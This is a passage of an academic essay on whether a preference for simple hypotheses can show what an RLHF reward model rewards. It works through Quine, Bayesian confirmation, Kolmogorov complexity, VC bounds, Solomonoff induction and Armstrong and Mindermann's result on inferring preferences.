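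The problem is probably less serious for correctness than for harm or helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues say that labels are a reasonable guide when raters understand the question in the same way and have settled views, and factual questions come closer to meeting these conditions. Developers can check whether raters answer consistently by showing them about 5% of the items twice, which would be 50 of the 1,000 pairs in the example. If the rater often switched answers, the labels would be a more likely cause of the padding result.

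Repeating the same question to a rater cannot catch every fault. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question. The practical success of RLHF does not prove that the labels are sound either. Flaws in the labels may be harmless in ordinary use, or they may go unnoticed because developers also use human judgments to evaluate the finished chatbots, and those judgments may have the same flaws.

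### Can a hypothesis survive any test?

A determined developer might keep believing that the model tracks correctness whatever the tests showed, by blaming one of the many auxiliary assumptions. Quine (1951) made a general claim of this kind in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*: "Any statement can be held true come what may". He pictured our beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we must revise some of them, but we can choose which. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can keep the belief by pleading hallucination. Quine also held that any belief can be revised, even a law of logic.

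Philosophers often speak of the "Duhem-Quine thesis", but Gillies separates the two men's claims. Duhem was writing about physics, and argued that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. Quine extended the point to all knowledge and added that we can always keep the assumption we prefer. The addition needs more support than Duhem's logic supplies. If H and A are not both true, H may still be true. But to keep H and also account for what happened, the developer needs a new set of auxiliary assumptions, A′, such that

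H and A′ together imply not-O.

In *The Duhemian Argument*, Grünbaum (1959) objected that logic does not guarantee that a suitable A′ exists, so someone has to find one in each case. He directed this objection at Duhem, but it applies mainly to the stronger claim.

A hypothesis can always be saved from a failed test by changing what its words mean. In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh recounts Grünbaum's example of the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic. People who drink buttermilk and stay well do not refute this hypothesis if "ordinary buttermilk" is redefined to mean arsenic. Similarly, the developer could save "the model rewards correctness" by redefining "correct" to include every long answer. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". In *The Status of the D-Thesis*, Quinn (1969) reviewed the arguments about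 a more precise version and found it neither proven nor refuted.

Laudan (1990) argued in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that people's ability to cling to a belief against any evidence shows only that they can be stubborn. Quine's claim threatens scientific method only if clinging to the belief is always reasonable, which would mean that the evidence supports a flat earth as well as a round one. Laudan found no argument in Quine's paper that it is always reasonable.

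Laudan also distinguished two ways of reconciling a hypothesis with a bad result. The developer could drop the assumption that the edit changed only length, without replacing it. H would no longer conflict with the rise in scores, but it would also predict nothing about padded answers and would lose the support of any earlier tests that used similar edits. Alternatively, the developer could replace the assumption with another, such as that the padding made the answers clearer and that the model uses clarity as a sign of correctness. This explains the rise and also allows a new test, because readers can judge whether the padded answers are clearer.

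According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine's defenders reply that the standards by which Laudan calls a revision unreasonable are themselves beliefs, so they are open to revision too. That may be a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify scientific method from scratch, but it is less of a problem for a developer and a critic who already agree on what counts as good evidence. Verhaegh argues that Quine was making only a logical point and accepted that there are other reasonable grounds for choosing what to revise.

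Elliott Sober, whom Verhaegh discusses, gives the example of a woman whose pregnancy test result surprises her. She may suspect a false positive, but the result gives her no reason to change her mind about how reliable such tests are in general. She would need a different experiment to find that out. Likewise, the developer needs something other than the reward model's scores to find out whether the padding changed only length.

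### Dividing the blame

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that probability theory can show how much a failed test counts against each assumption, which logic alone cannot do. The method is to give each assumption a probability before the test, estimate how likely the result would be under each combination of assumptions, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

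For the padding test, let A now be only the assumption that the edit changed nothing but length, and assume the other auxiliary assumptions are true. Suppose the developer gives H a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the scores would rise only by chance, with a probability of 0.05. If H is true but the edit changed something else, the probability of a rise is about 0.5. If H is false and the edit changed only length, it is 0.9. If both are false, it is 0.6.

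| Combination | Probability before the test | Chance of a rise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| H true, A false | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| H false, A true | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 |
| H false, A false | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 |

The products add up to 0.340, the overall chance of a rise. H is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is (0.024 + 0.160) / 0.340, or about 0.54. A is true in the first and third rows, so its new probability is (0.024 + 0.108) / 0.340, or about 0.39. The result counts against both assumptions, but the developer can still think it slightly more likely than not that the model tracks correctness.

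The verdict on H depends heavily on how much the developer trusted the edit beforehand:

| Probability of A before the test | H after a rise | A after a rise | H if there is no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The same rise in scores lowers the probability of H from 0.8 to about 0.25 if the edit is careful, but only to 0.68 if it is careless, because the developer can then easily attribute the rise to a mistake in the edit. Passing the test also supports H more when the edit is careful.

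Checking the edit after the test likewise changes which assumption is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the developer starts with the 0.6, sees the scores rise, and then asks careful readers, who don't need to see the reward model's scores, to compare the two versions. If they establish that only the length changed, the probability of H drops from 0.54 to 0.18, but if they establish that the padding added true details, it rises to 0.77, nearly where it began.

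A failed test often does not count most against the assumption that was least probable at the start. Dorling shows this with a case from the history of astronomy. Observations showed the moon's motion slowly speeding up, and scientists celebrated when Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for it. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, which meant that the theory did not account for the observations. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter.

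Dorling argues that this apparent favoritism was rational. He gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. After the correction, the theory fell only to 0.897, while the assumption fell to about 0.003. Swapping the starting probabilities makes surprisingly little difference, since the theory then falls to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.07. Newton's theory held up because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to explain the moon's motion. Dorling estimated that about 2% of them could.

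The padding test shows the same effect if we change one number. Suppose every serious rival to H also predicted that clean padding would leave the scores unchanged, so that the 0.9 in the table became 0.05. The probability of H would then fall only from 0.8 to 0.77, and that of A would fall to 0.13. But "the model rewards length" is an obvious rival that predicts the rise, so the actual result lowers the probability of H further. Dorling thought theories in the social sciences are usually in the same position as H, because it is easy to think of a plausible rival that would have predicted the awkward result.

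The developer has to choose the starting probabilities, because the Bayesian method does not supply them. Two developers who choose different ones can look at the same scores and blame different assumptions, even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake. The hardest numbers to justify are those for "H false", which covers every rival hypothesis, including ones nobody has thought of. Dorling recommends repeating the calculation with other plausible figures to see whether the conclusion holds. In the padding example it does not hold very well, which is a good reason to check the edit before arguing about the reward model.

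### Simplicity as a reason to keep a hypothesis

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine says that conservatism and the search for simplicity guide people when they revise their beliefs. Conservatism means disturbing existing beliefs as little as possible. Both considerations appear again in *The Web of Belief*, which he wrote with J. S. Ullian. *Interlude* (2012), a blog post about the book, quotes its remark that we "cheerfully sacrifice simplicity of a part for greater simplicity of the whole".

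This is a problem for anyone who hopes to test a simple hypothesis and then accept it because it is simple. After the padding test, the developer could replace H with "the model rewards correctness, plus a bonus for length", or keep H and decide that the padding made the answers clearer. Keeping H leaves the account of the reward model short and changes only a belief about one batch of edits, so both of Quine's considerations seem to favor it. The developer could defend H in a similar way after each later failed test.

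Keeping H becomes harder to justify as the explanations needed to protect it accumulate. If ten different ways of lengthening an answer all raise its score, the developer needs ten separate explanations to keep H, while a single bonus for length would explain all ten results more simply. But there is no formula for when to give up H. Verhaegh quotes Quine's later admission that "no general calibration of either conservatism or simplicity is known". Duhem had described much the same standoff between a physicist who keeps repairing an old theory and one who would rather replace it with a simpler one.

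The developer in the example may already have protected H in this way before running any new test. "Rewards correctness" fitted the scores perfectly only after the developer discarded 20 pairs as noise. The developer chose to blame the rater's careless clicks, revising an auxiliary assumption to keep the hypothesis. That may have been the right choice. But if the developer made it because "rewards correctness" was simple, simplicity helped produce the perfect fit, and the developer counts simplicity twice by then choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits.

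Quine (1963) noticed a related bias in how people judge whether a claim was right. If someone reports a measurement as 5.2 and a better instrument gives 5.23, we say that the new reading confirms the old one and adds detail. If the first report was 5.21, we say that it was wrong, although it was closer. Quine suspected that simple hypotheses often benefit from the same leniency. A developer who says that the model rewards correctness, and then finds a small bonus for length, may call this a refinement, but one who predicts a bonus of 0.3 points per 100 words, and then finds 0.5, would have to admit an error. If people allow simple hypotheses larger errors, those hypotheses will seem to pass more tests, but this is not evidence that they are true. Developers can limit the leniency by writing down, before they see any scores, how large a rise would count against the hypothesis.

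## What makes a hypothesis simpler, and whether simpler means likelier

Anyone who uses the argument from simplicity has to say which of two hypotheses is simpler and give a reason to think the simpler one is likelier to be true. Neither is easy. Philosophers and computer scientists define simplicity in several ways, which give different results for the developer's example. Under some definitions, "rewards correctness" and "rewards length" are equally simple. Under one, "rewards length" is clearly simpler, and another can't be used to compare single hypotheses.

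### Entities, parameters, bits and capacity

Occam's razor advises people not to multiply entities beyond necessity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* says this kind of simplicity concerns how simple a theory represents nature as being. For a reward model, the natural things to count are the properties of an answer that affect its score. "Rewards correctness" and "rewards length" each involve one property, and "rewards correctness, plus a bonus for length" involves two. By this count, the first two hypotheses are equally simple, and both are simpler than the third. The count also depends on what is treated as one property. Someone who treats getting history right and getting arithmetic right as different properties will count many properties in "rewards correctness".

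Another approach is to count adjustable parameters, the numbers one has to set to fit a hypothesis to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The grue-like rule that switches from correctness to length at 500 words has one, the cut-off. "Rewards correctness" and "rewards length" both have none, so they tie on this measure too.

The number of parameters can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of the curves y = sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of points for which, whichever points we choose, some value of α makes the curve positive at those points and negative at the rest, so this one-parameter family can fit almost anything. The count also depends on how we write the parameters. For example, we can combine two parameters, 0.25 and 0.71, into one by alternating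 their digits to get 0.2751.

Description length, unlike the other counts, usually gives a clear ranking of single hypotheses. Choose a programming language U that can express any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis h is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

K_U(h) = min{|p| : p is a program in U that computes h}.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. By this measure, "rewards length" is far simpler than "rewards correctness", at least in ordinary programming languages.

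Capacity is a property of a class of hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis in a class labels answers "good" or "bad". The class shatters a set of answers if, for every possible way of labeling them, some hypothesis in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

The class of all rules of the form "an answer is good if it has more than k words" shatters a single answer of 300 words, because k = 200 makes the answer good and k = 400 makes it bad. Given two answers, of 100 and 300 words, some rule labels both good, neither good, or only the longer one good, but no rule labels only the shorter one good. The class therefore has VC dimension 1. Adding the rules "an answer is good if it has fewer than k words" raises the dimension to 2. The larger class can shatter two answers but not three, because no rule labels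 only the middle one good. The sine curves have infinite VC dimension despite their single parameter.

Sterkenburg prefers capacity to the other measures because it doesn't depend on how anyone writes the hypotheses down. But a class containing only one hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, whether that hypothesis concerns length, correctness or anything else, because shattering even one answer takes two hypotheses that label it differently.

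### How much the choice of language matters

If the argument from simplicity is to rank single hypotheses, description length looks like the best candidate, but it depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_U(h) − K_V(h)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. If the interpreter takes a bits, putting it in front of any V program gives a U program, so K_U(h) is at most K_V(h) + a. Likewise, if an interpreter for U written in V takes b bits, K_V(h) is at most K_U(h) + b. The constant c is the larger of a and b, so it depends on the two languages but not on the hypothesis.

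The choice of language matters little for very long descriptions. If c is 10,000 bits and the shortest descriptions are a billion bits long, their lengths in the two languages differ by at most one part in 100,000. But 10,000 bits could easily exceed the difference in length between two short hypotheses about a reward model, and then the hypothesis that is shorter in one language can be longer in the other.

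Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that it matters whether we choose the languages or the data first. If we fix two languages first, their measures of complexity per symbol converge as the data sequence gets longer. If we fix the sequence first, we can choose languages whose measures of its complexity differ by any amount. For example, someone could design a language with a one-symbol command for "check whether this answer is correct", which would make "the reward model rewards correctness" about as simple as a hypothesis can be.

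Nobody has found a neutral language to compare that one with, though most people would call it rigged. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the study of prediction by description length, spent a long time looking for an objective choice of language. He eventually gave up and accepted that the choice is subjective, part of what a person brings to the data, as Sterkenburg (2016) recounts in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*.

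### A million to one

People usually convert description length into probability by giving each hypothesis a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. If the program for "rewards length" is 20 bits shorter than the program for "rewards correctness", the prior odds in favor of "rewards length" are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1, even though 20 bits is only two and a half characters of ordinary text.

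Bayes' rule updates these odds when data come in:

odds after = odds before × P(data | length) / P(data | correctness).

Both hypotheses predict the same ranking for the 980 pairs in which the correct answer is longer, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Another million such pairs would not change them either. The developer's near certainty that the model rewards length would come entirely from the prior.

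Now suppose the developer switches to a language with convenient commands for looking up facts, which shifts the difference by 30 bits. The reward model hasn't changed, but the correctness program is now 10 bits shorter, so the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of correctness.

The real gap between the two programs would be much larger than 20 bits. A program that can check facts on many subjects might need millions of bits more than one that counts characters, so an analyst who relied on the prior would judge almost every reward model unlikely to measure correctness. Describing each hypothesis as an addition to an existing language model, which already contains many facts, could remove most of the gap, but that is also a choice of description language.

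Evidence can overcome a 20-bit gap quickly if it comes from pairs on which the hypotheses disagree. Suppose each hypothesis assigns a 95% probability to the ranking it predicts. Each such pair that is ranked as the correctness hypothesis predicts then multiplies the odds in favor of that hypothesis by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

| Evidence, starting 20 bits in favor of length | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|
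| 980 pairs on which the hypotheses agree | 1,048,576 to 1 for length |
| The 20 discarded pairs as well (11 for correctness, 9 for length) | About 2,900 to 1 for length |
| Five new pairs instead of the 20, all for correctness | About 2.4 to 1 for correctness |

In the original data, only the pairs that the developer discarded as noise were relevant to the question. But a near-even split fits neither hypothesis well and suggests that the model does something else.

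The prior is also a problem for the reliance premise. A hypothesis 10 bits longer than the simplest one has 1/1,024 of its probability, but there are up to 1,024 times as many programs of that length. If 1,024 of them fit the data, together they are as probable as the simplest hypothesis, which then has at most a 50% chance of being true.

Some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so nearly all very long programs must have tiny probabilities. This is an argument for the prior, but it constrains only the probabilities of very long programs. It doesn't imply that the shorter of two particular programs is likelier, and a prior that favored correctness over length by a million to one would also satisfy the constraint.

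### Solomonoff's prior and the charge of circularity

In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses all programs at once. Imagine feeding a universal computer a stream of random bits, tossing a coin for each. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with a probability of one in 1,024. The chance that the computer's output begins with a given sequence σ is

Q(σ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that prints σ and stops being able to if one cuts bits off its end. To find the probability that the next bit is b, one divides Q(σb) by Q(σ). Continuations with short programs get more probability, so the method has a preference for simplicity built in.

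Solomonoff later proved a limit on the method's prediction errors. Suppose the data come from a source S that a computer could at least approximate, and let W(S) be the weight the method gives to S. The expected total error of its predictions, measured in bits, is then at most −log₂ W(S), however many predictions it makes. For a source with weight one in a million, that is about 20 bits, so the errors must eventually shrink to almost nothing. This looks like a proof of Occam's razor, because a method that prefers simplicity reliably finds the truth.

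Sterkenburg (2016) uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) to argue that the proof is circular. There is a Solomonoff predictor for every universal computer, and the theorem shows that these are exactly the Bayesian predictors whose computable prior gives some weight to every source of the kind just described. Choosing a computer therefore amounts to choosing a prior. The error bound holds for any Bayesian predictor that gives the true source some weight. Solomonoff's method is reliable because it gives weight to every computable source, so its reliability depends on the assumption that the true source is computable. The guarantee holds whether a predictor starts out a million to one in favor of length or a million to one against it.

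No computer can run Solomonoff's method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor considered no more than 50% likely, so the predictor never learns to predict the sequence. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence therefore can't be computable, and practical versions of Solomonoff's method have to be approximations. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that this is awkward, because people need the approximations to make predictions but appeal to the uncomputable ideal when someone objects that the results depend on the language.

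Even if an analyst could use the method to predict a reward model's scores, the guarantee would limit the analyst's total error but not when the errors occur. An analyst who starts with a strong belief that the model rewards length, when it in fact rewards correctness, may predict every score well until the first pairs on which the two hypotheses make different predictions, and then make several bad mistakes in a row. If those pairs first appear after the developer has trained a chatbot on the scores, the guarantee has not helped.

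### Quine on why simple theories seem to do well

Quine (1963), in *On simple theories of a complex world*, starts from the same dependence on language. If the basic concepts of one conceptual scheme are derived concepts in another, the simpler of two hypotheses in the first scheme may be the more complex in the second. Quine therefore finds it implausible that simplicity is a mark of objective truth, and asks why people believe it is.

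Wishful thinking is part of the answer, and so is perception. The gaps between words sometimes line up to form white paths down a printed page. Readers notice these paths only when they are straight or gently curved, so a typesetter can hide one without removing it by making it crooked.

Quine also finds a bias in the way scientists design tests. His example is a test that yields "evidence either of uniformity or of nothing". Suppose a researcher trains a dog to respond to various stimuli and draws a map of which ones it treats as similar. A critic objects that the map only reflects the order of the experiments. The researcher then repeats the experiments in a different order on another dog. If the maps match, the researcher has evidence that they are genuine and that the two dogs are alike. If they don't, the researcher has no evidence of anything, not even that the dogs differ.

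The developer of a reward model can easily set up a test that could support a simple hypothesis but not a more complex one. Suppose the developer trains two models with different random seeds and believes only the findings that show up in both. This could confirm that both models reward correctness, but not that one rewards correctness and the other length, because the developer would dismiss the difference as noise. Similarly, a benchmark of short answers can support the hypothesis that a model rewards correctness, but not the hypothesis that it rewards correctness only in short answers.

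These biases, together with the lenient scoring of round numbers and simple curves, make simple hypotheses more likely to pass tests. Quine says this partly justifies, in "an odd way", the maxim that nature is simple, because a simple hypothesis has a better chance of confirmation if scientists' criteria often prevent them from confirming its complex rival. But he thinks these biases are only part of the explanation, because complex hypotheses are often just as open to testing, and people still expect the simple one to win. He leaves open whether biased tests and lenient scoring account for the rest.

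Quine's account supports the developer in predicting that the hypothesis "rewards correctness" will probably keep passing the kinds of tests it has already passed, even if it is false.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for local facts

A doctor who sees a patient with a fever, a cough and a headache will usually diagnose one illness rather than three. Doctors know that flu often causes all three symptoms and that people rarely catch three unrelated illnesses in a week, so this apparent use of Occam's razor also relies on medical knowledge. If they knew instead that the three illnesses usually occurred together, they would be right to prefer the more complicated diagnosis.

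Elliott Sober takes this view of simplicity in general. Sterkenburg reports that Sober called simplicity a "surrogate" for specific background facts in a 1988 book, and that John Norton later defended a similar view. In his analysis of curve fitting, Norton lists three conditions that must hold before it makes sense to try simple curves first. The errors in the data must behave as the method assumes, the formulas must match the processes that produce the data, and the curves tried first must correspond to the stronger or more probable processes. If these conditions hold, they justify the inference without any further support from simplicity.

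On Sober's view, a developer may have good reason to believe that a reward model rewards correctness. The developer may know, for example, that the raters checked every answer against a key and that the answers in each pair were matched for length. Another developer may know that the raters worked quickly and that earlier reward models with similar training favored long answers, and should therefore suspect that the model rewards length. The simplicity of the favored hypothesis adds no support in either case. Sober's view allows the conclusion of the argument from simplicity, but it replaces the truth premise with facts that the developer has to find.

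### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly offers a justification for Occam's razor that doesn't assume the world is simple. It concerns how often people have to change their minds on the way to the truth. In a passage Sterkenburg quotes, Kelly says a preference for simplicity keeps us on "the straightest possible path to the truth".

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many properties of an answer affect a reward model's scores. Some effects are so small that they show up only after a lot of testing, so the analyst can never rule out another one. So far, only correctness has shown an effect, so an analyst who follows Occam's razor says "one". If length later shows an effect too, the analyst switches to "two", which is one change of mind.

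Another analyst says "two" straight away. The tests continue and no further effect appears. If there is only one effect, this analyst must eventually switch to "one" to reach the truth. But the effect of length may appear right after the switch and force a return to "two". This analyst would then have changed their mind twice, while the first analyst did so only once. The same can happen to anyone who counts an effect before the tests show it.

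This argument does not make "one" probable. The first analyst may be wrong for years, and the argument puts no limit on how long. It supports an order for trying hypotheses, so it justifies the razor as a rule of method but not the truth premise. It also doesn't favor "rewards correctness" over "rewards length", or the reverse, because each involves one property. At most, a developer could use it to justify starting with a single property and adding others as tests reveal them.

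### Counting hypotheses, simple or not

A theorem from computer science seems to give a better reason to prefer simple hypotheses. "Occam's Razor" (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) proves that learners who find short hypotheses that fit the data will probably predict well. The theorem is stated in the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires a learner to have a high chance of reaching a low error rate.

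The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong about more than 5% of pairs from some source. The chance that it fits 1,000 independent such pairs without a mistake is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 1 in 2⁷⁴. There are fewer than 2⁶¹ programs of up to 60 bits, so the chance that any of the bad ones fits all 1,000 pairs is at most 2⁶¹/2⁷⁴, or about 1 in 8,000. A developer who decides in advance to consider only programs of up to 60 bits, and finds one that fits perfectly, can be fairly confident in its predictions. With a limit of 80 bits, the same calculation gives an upper bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

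Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, objects that the length of the programs plays no part in this reasoning. The reasoning relies only on there being fewer than 2⁶¹ of them, so any other set of that size would do. Herrmann proves a similar theorem for an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, this one would justify preferring complex ones, and Herrmann concludes that neither does. Learning succeeds when the learner has narrowed the hypotheses down to a small enough set and the set is sure to contain one that is approximately right. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which it assumes without stating.

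The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point in a note called *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all the programs and lets the learner consider only those with prime numbers. Most programs with very large numbers are long and complicated, but the bound still holds because there are few enough primes. A random selection of the same density would work equally well.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the Anti-Occam learner isn't well defined. A hypothesis can have infinitely many programs, because one can always add a useless line, so there may be no "most complex" ones. They also argue that the Occam learner doesn't need Herrmann's unstated assumption. Its length limit depends on the length of the true hypothesis and is never lower, so the truth is always in the set. A learner that doesn't know the right limit can start with the shortest programs and keep raising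 the limit until one works. It can't similarly start with the longest programs and work down. A learner restricted to prime-numbered programs, or any other arbitrary selection, needs some prior reason to think that the truth is among them.

This is a good reply to the Anti-Occam theorem, but it does not refute Herrmann's main conclusion, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree. They see short programs as a convenient starting point when people know little about the problem, but find no reason here to think that short hypotheses are likelier to be true. They trace the point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They think the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose", which scientists use to make technical results sound important and philosophers sometimes take too literally.

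The counting argument supports a limited prediction about a reward model. If a short program reproduces the model's rankings on 1,000 pairs, it will probably reproduce most of the rankings on new pairs from the same source, whether the program counts words or checks facts.

### An argument for simple classes

Sterkenburg accepts that the number of hypotheses matters and their individual complexity doesn't, and builds a justification on that basis. It is a means-ends argument, which recommends simplicity to people who want a certain kind of guarantee. Let d be the VC dimension of a class of hypotheses, m the number of independent training cases, and δ the risk of an unrepresentative sample that one is willing to accept. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every hypothesis in the class on the training cases differs from its error rate on new cases by no more than

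C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / m),

where C is a constant. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. A class with a smaller d gives a tighter one, and a class with an infinite d gives none. People who want the guarantee therefore have a reason to choose a simple class, whether or not they believe that the world is simple.

A related formula for finite classes has no unknown constant. For N hypotheses, the gap is at most √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). With m = 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the bound is about 6 percentage points for a class of 100 hypotheses and 9 for a class of a million. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses it is 59 points, which is too loose to be useful.

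The guarantee is tightest when the class contains a single hypothesis, but then there is nothing to learn. Prior knowledge therefore has to limit how small the class becomes. The guarantee is only that a learner can find nearly the best hypothesis in its class, and even the best may be poor. A learner that considers only rules about length, for example, will miss any better rule about something else. Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg discusses, objected that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees, but argues that people always bring beliefs to a problem and that, according to the theory, they should express those beliefs as a class that is as simple as the beliefs allow.

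People often don't know enough to pick one small class. They can instead order a series of classes from simple to complex and have the learner trade fit against a penalty for each class's capacity. Sterkenburg argues that the learner then stands to gain a lot and lose little, even if the truth turns out to be complex. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If a good hypothesis turns up in class 25, the bound on the error is a little over half of what it would be for a learner that treated all the classes as one. If the only good hypotheses are in class 100, the bound is about 2% worse. The people who set up the problem still have to choose the series, and a badly chosen one won't provide this advantage.

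An analyst can apply the same reasoning to a finished reward model. Before looking at any scores, the analyst writes down 100 hypotheses about what the model rewards. In the developer's data, "rewards correctness" matches the model's ranking in 99.1% of pairs and "rewards length" in 98.9%. Allowing a margin of about 6 points, the analyst can expect both to match in at least 92% of new pairs from the same source. This guarantee covers every hypothesis on the list at once, so it gives no reason to prefer either of the two. The analyst has to write the list first because someone who invents a hypothesis to fit the scores has in effect searched a much larger class.

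The guarantee holds only for new cases from the same source, and the theory also does not easily explain why very large neural networks predict well. Kelly rejects this defense of Occam's razor partly because people act on their beliefs, and "actions can alter the world", including the source of the data. Sterkenburg accepts the point. Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores is such an action. In the original data, the wrong answer was longer in at most 2% of pairs. If that share rises to half, "rewards correctness" and "rewards length" will predict opposite rankings for half of the new pairs, so at least one of them will be wrong on at least a quarter of the new pairs.

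## Can simplicity separate what raters value from their mistakes?

Suppose a developer has established that a reward model rewards correctness and adds a bonus for length. That doesn't explain why the raters favored long answers. They may have wanted the extra detail, or they may have been unable to check the facts and taken length as a sign of knowledge. A chatbot should learn the preference but not the mistake, yet the raters' clicks can be the same in both cases.

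Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple hypotheses does not let us separate values from mistakes. They prove part of this claim, but much of their case depends on informal arguments.

### Values, planners and behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and represents what the person values. (It is not the reward model, which is a network the developer trains.) The planner p turns values into behavior, and includes all the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. The pair (p, R) explains the policy if

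p(R) = π.

The analyst is assumed to know a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so observing more of their behavior cannot help.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that turns every reward function, including R, into π. Even complete knowledge of a rater's behavior therefore rules out no hypothesis about what the rater values. Adding an amount b(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt x kept the answers in the same order, but here a reward function that reverses their order also fits the rater's behavior when paired with a suitable planner.

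An AI system that has to act without knowing R can do very badly. Suppose it must give one of two answers, each worth between −1 and 1. If it always gives the first, it can lose as much as 2, the largest possible loss, because the first may be worth −1 and the second 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives a similar bound for long sequences of decisions. Whatever the system does, it loses at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function.

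This is not very surprising, since the theorem assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple hypotheses, which is how researchers usually get around such results, doesn't work here.

### Three strange explanations of one choice

Suppose a rater compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one and picks the long one. Here are four explanations:

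| Explanation | Value of short correct answer | Value of long wrong answer | Why the rater picks the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | 1 | 0 | The rater can't check the facts and takes length as a sign of correctness |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | The rater would pick it whatever it was worth |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what the policy does | 0 | 1 | The rater picks the answer worth more |
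| The greedy pair with both parts negated | 0 | −1 | The rater picks the answer worth less |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner from the proof turns every reward function into π. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and it is paired with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. For the last pair, they define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

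All four pairs predict the same click, but training a chatbot to maximize their values would have very different effects. The sensible pair would lead to correct answers. With the indifferent pair, the chatbot could write anything. The greedy pair would reward whatever the rater would pick, including mistakes, and the negated pair would penalize those same choices.

### Why the strange explanations are short

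Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, so their result depends on the programming language. To exclude languages rigged in favor of one pair, they consider only those in which six basic operations are cheap:

- put a zero reward next to a planner
- put the greedy planner next to a reward function
- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
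- negate both parts of a pair
- turn a policy into its indifferent planner
- turn a policy π into the reward function R_π.

Sequences of these operations can convert any pair that explains the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For example, applying p to R gives π, which can be used to build the indifferent planner, and adding a zero reward completes the indifferent pair. A language is "c-reasonable" if such a conversion, or negating a pair, never adds more than c bits. How small c must be is left to intuition.

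Proposition 7 follows because converting the shortest pair that explains a rater's policy into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits. For example, if the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

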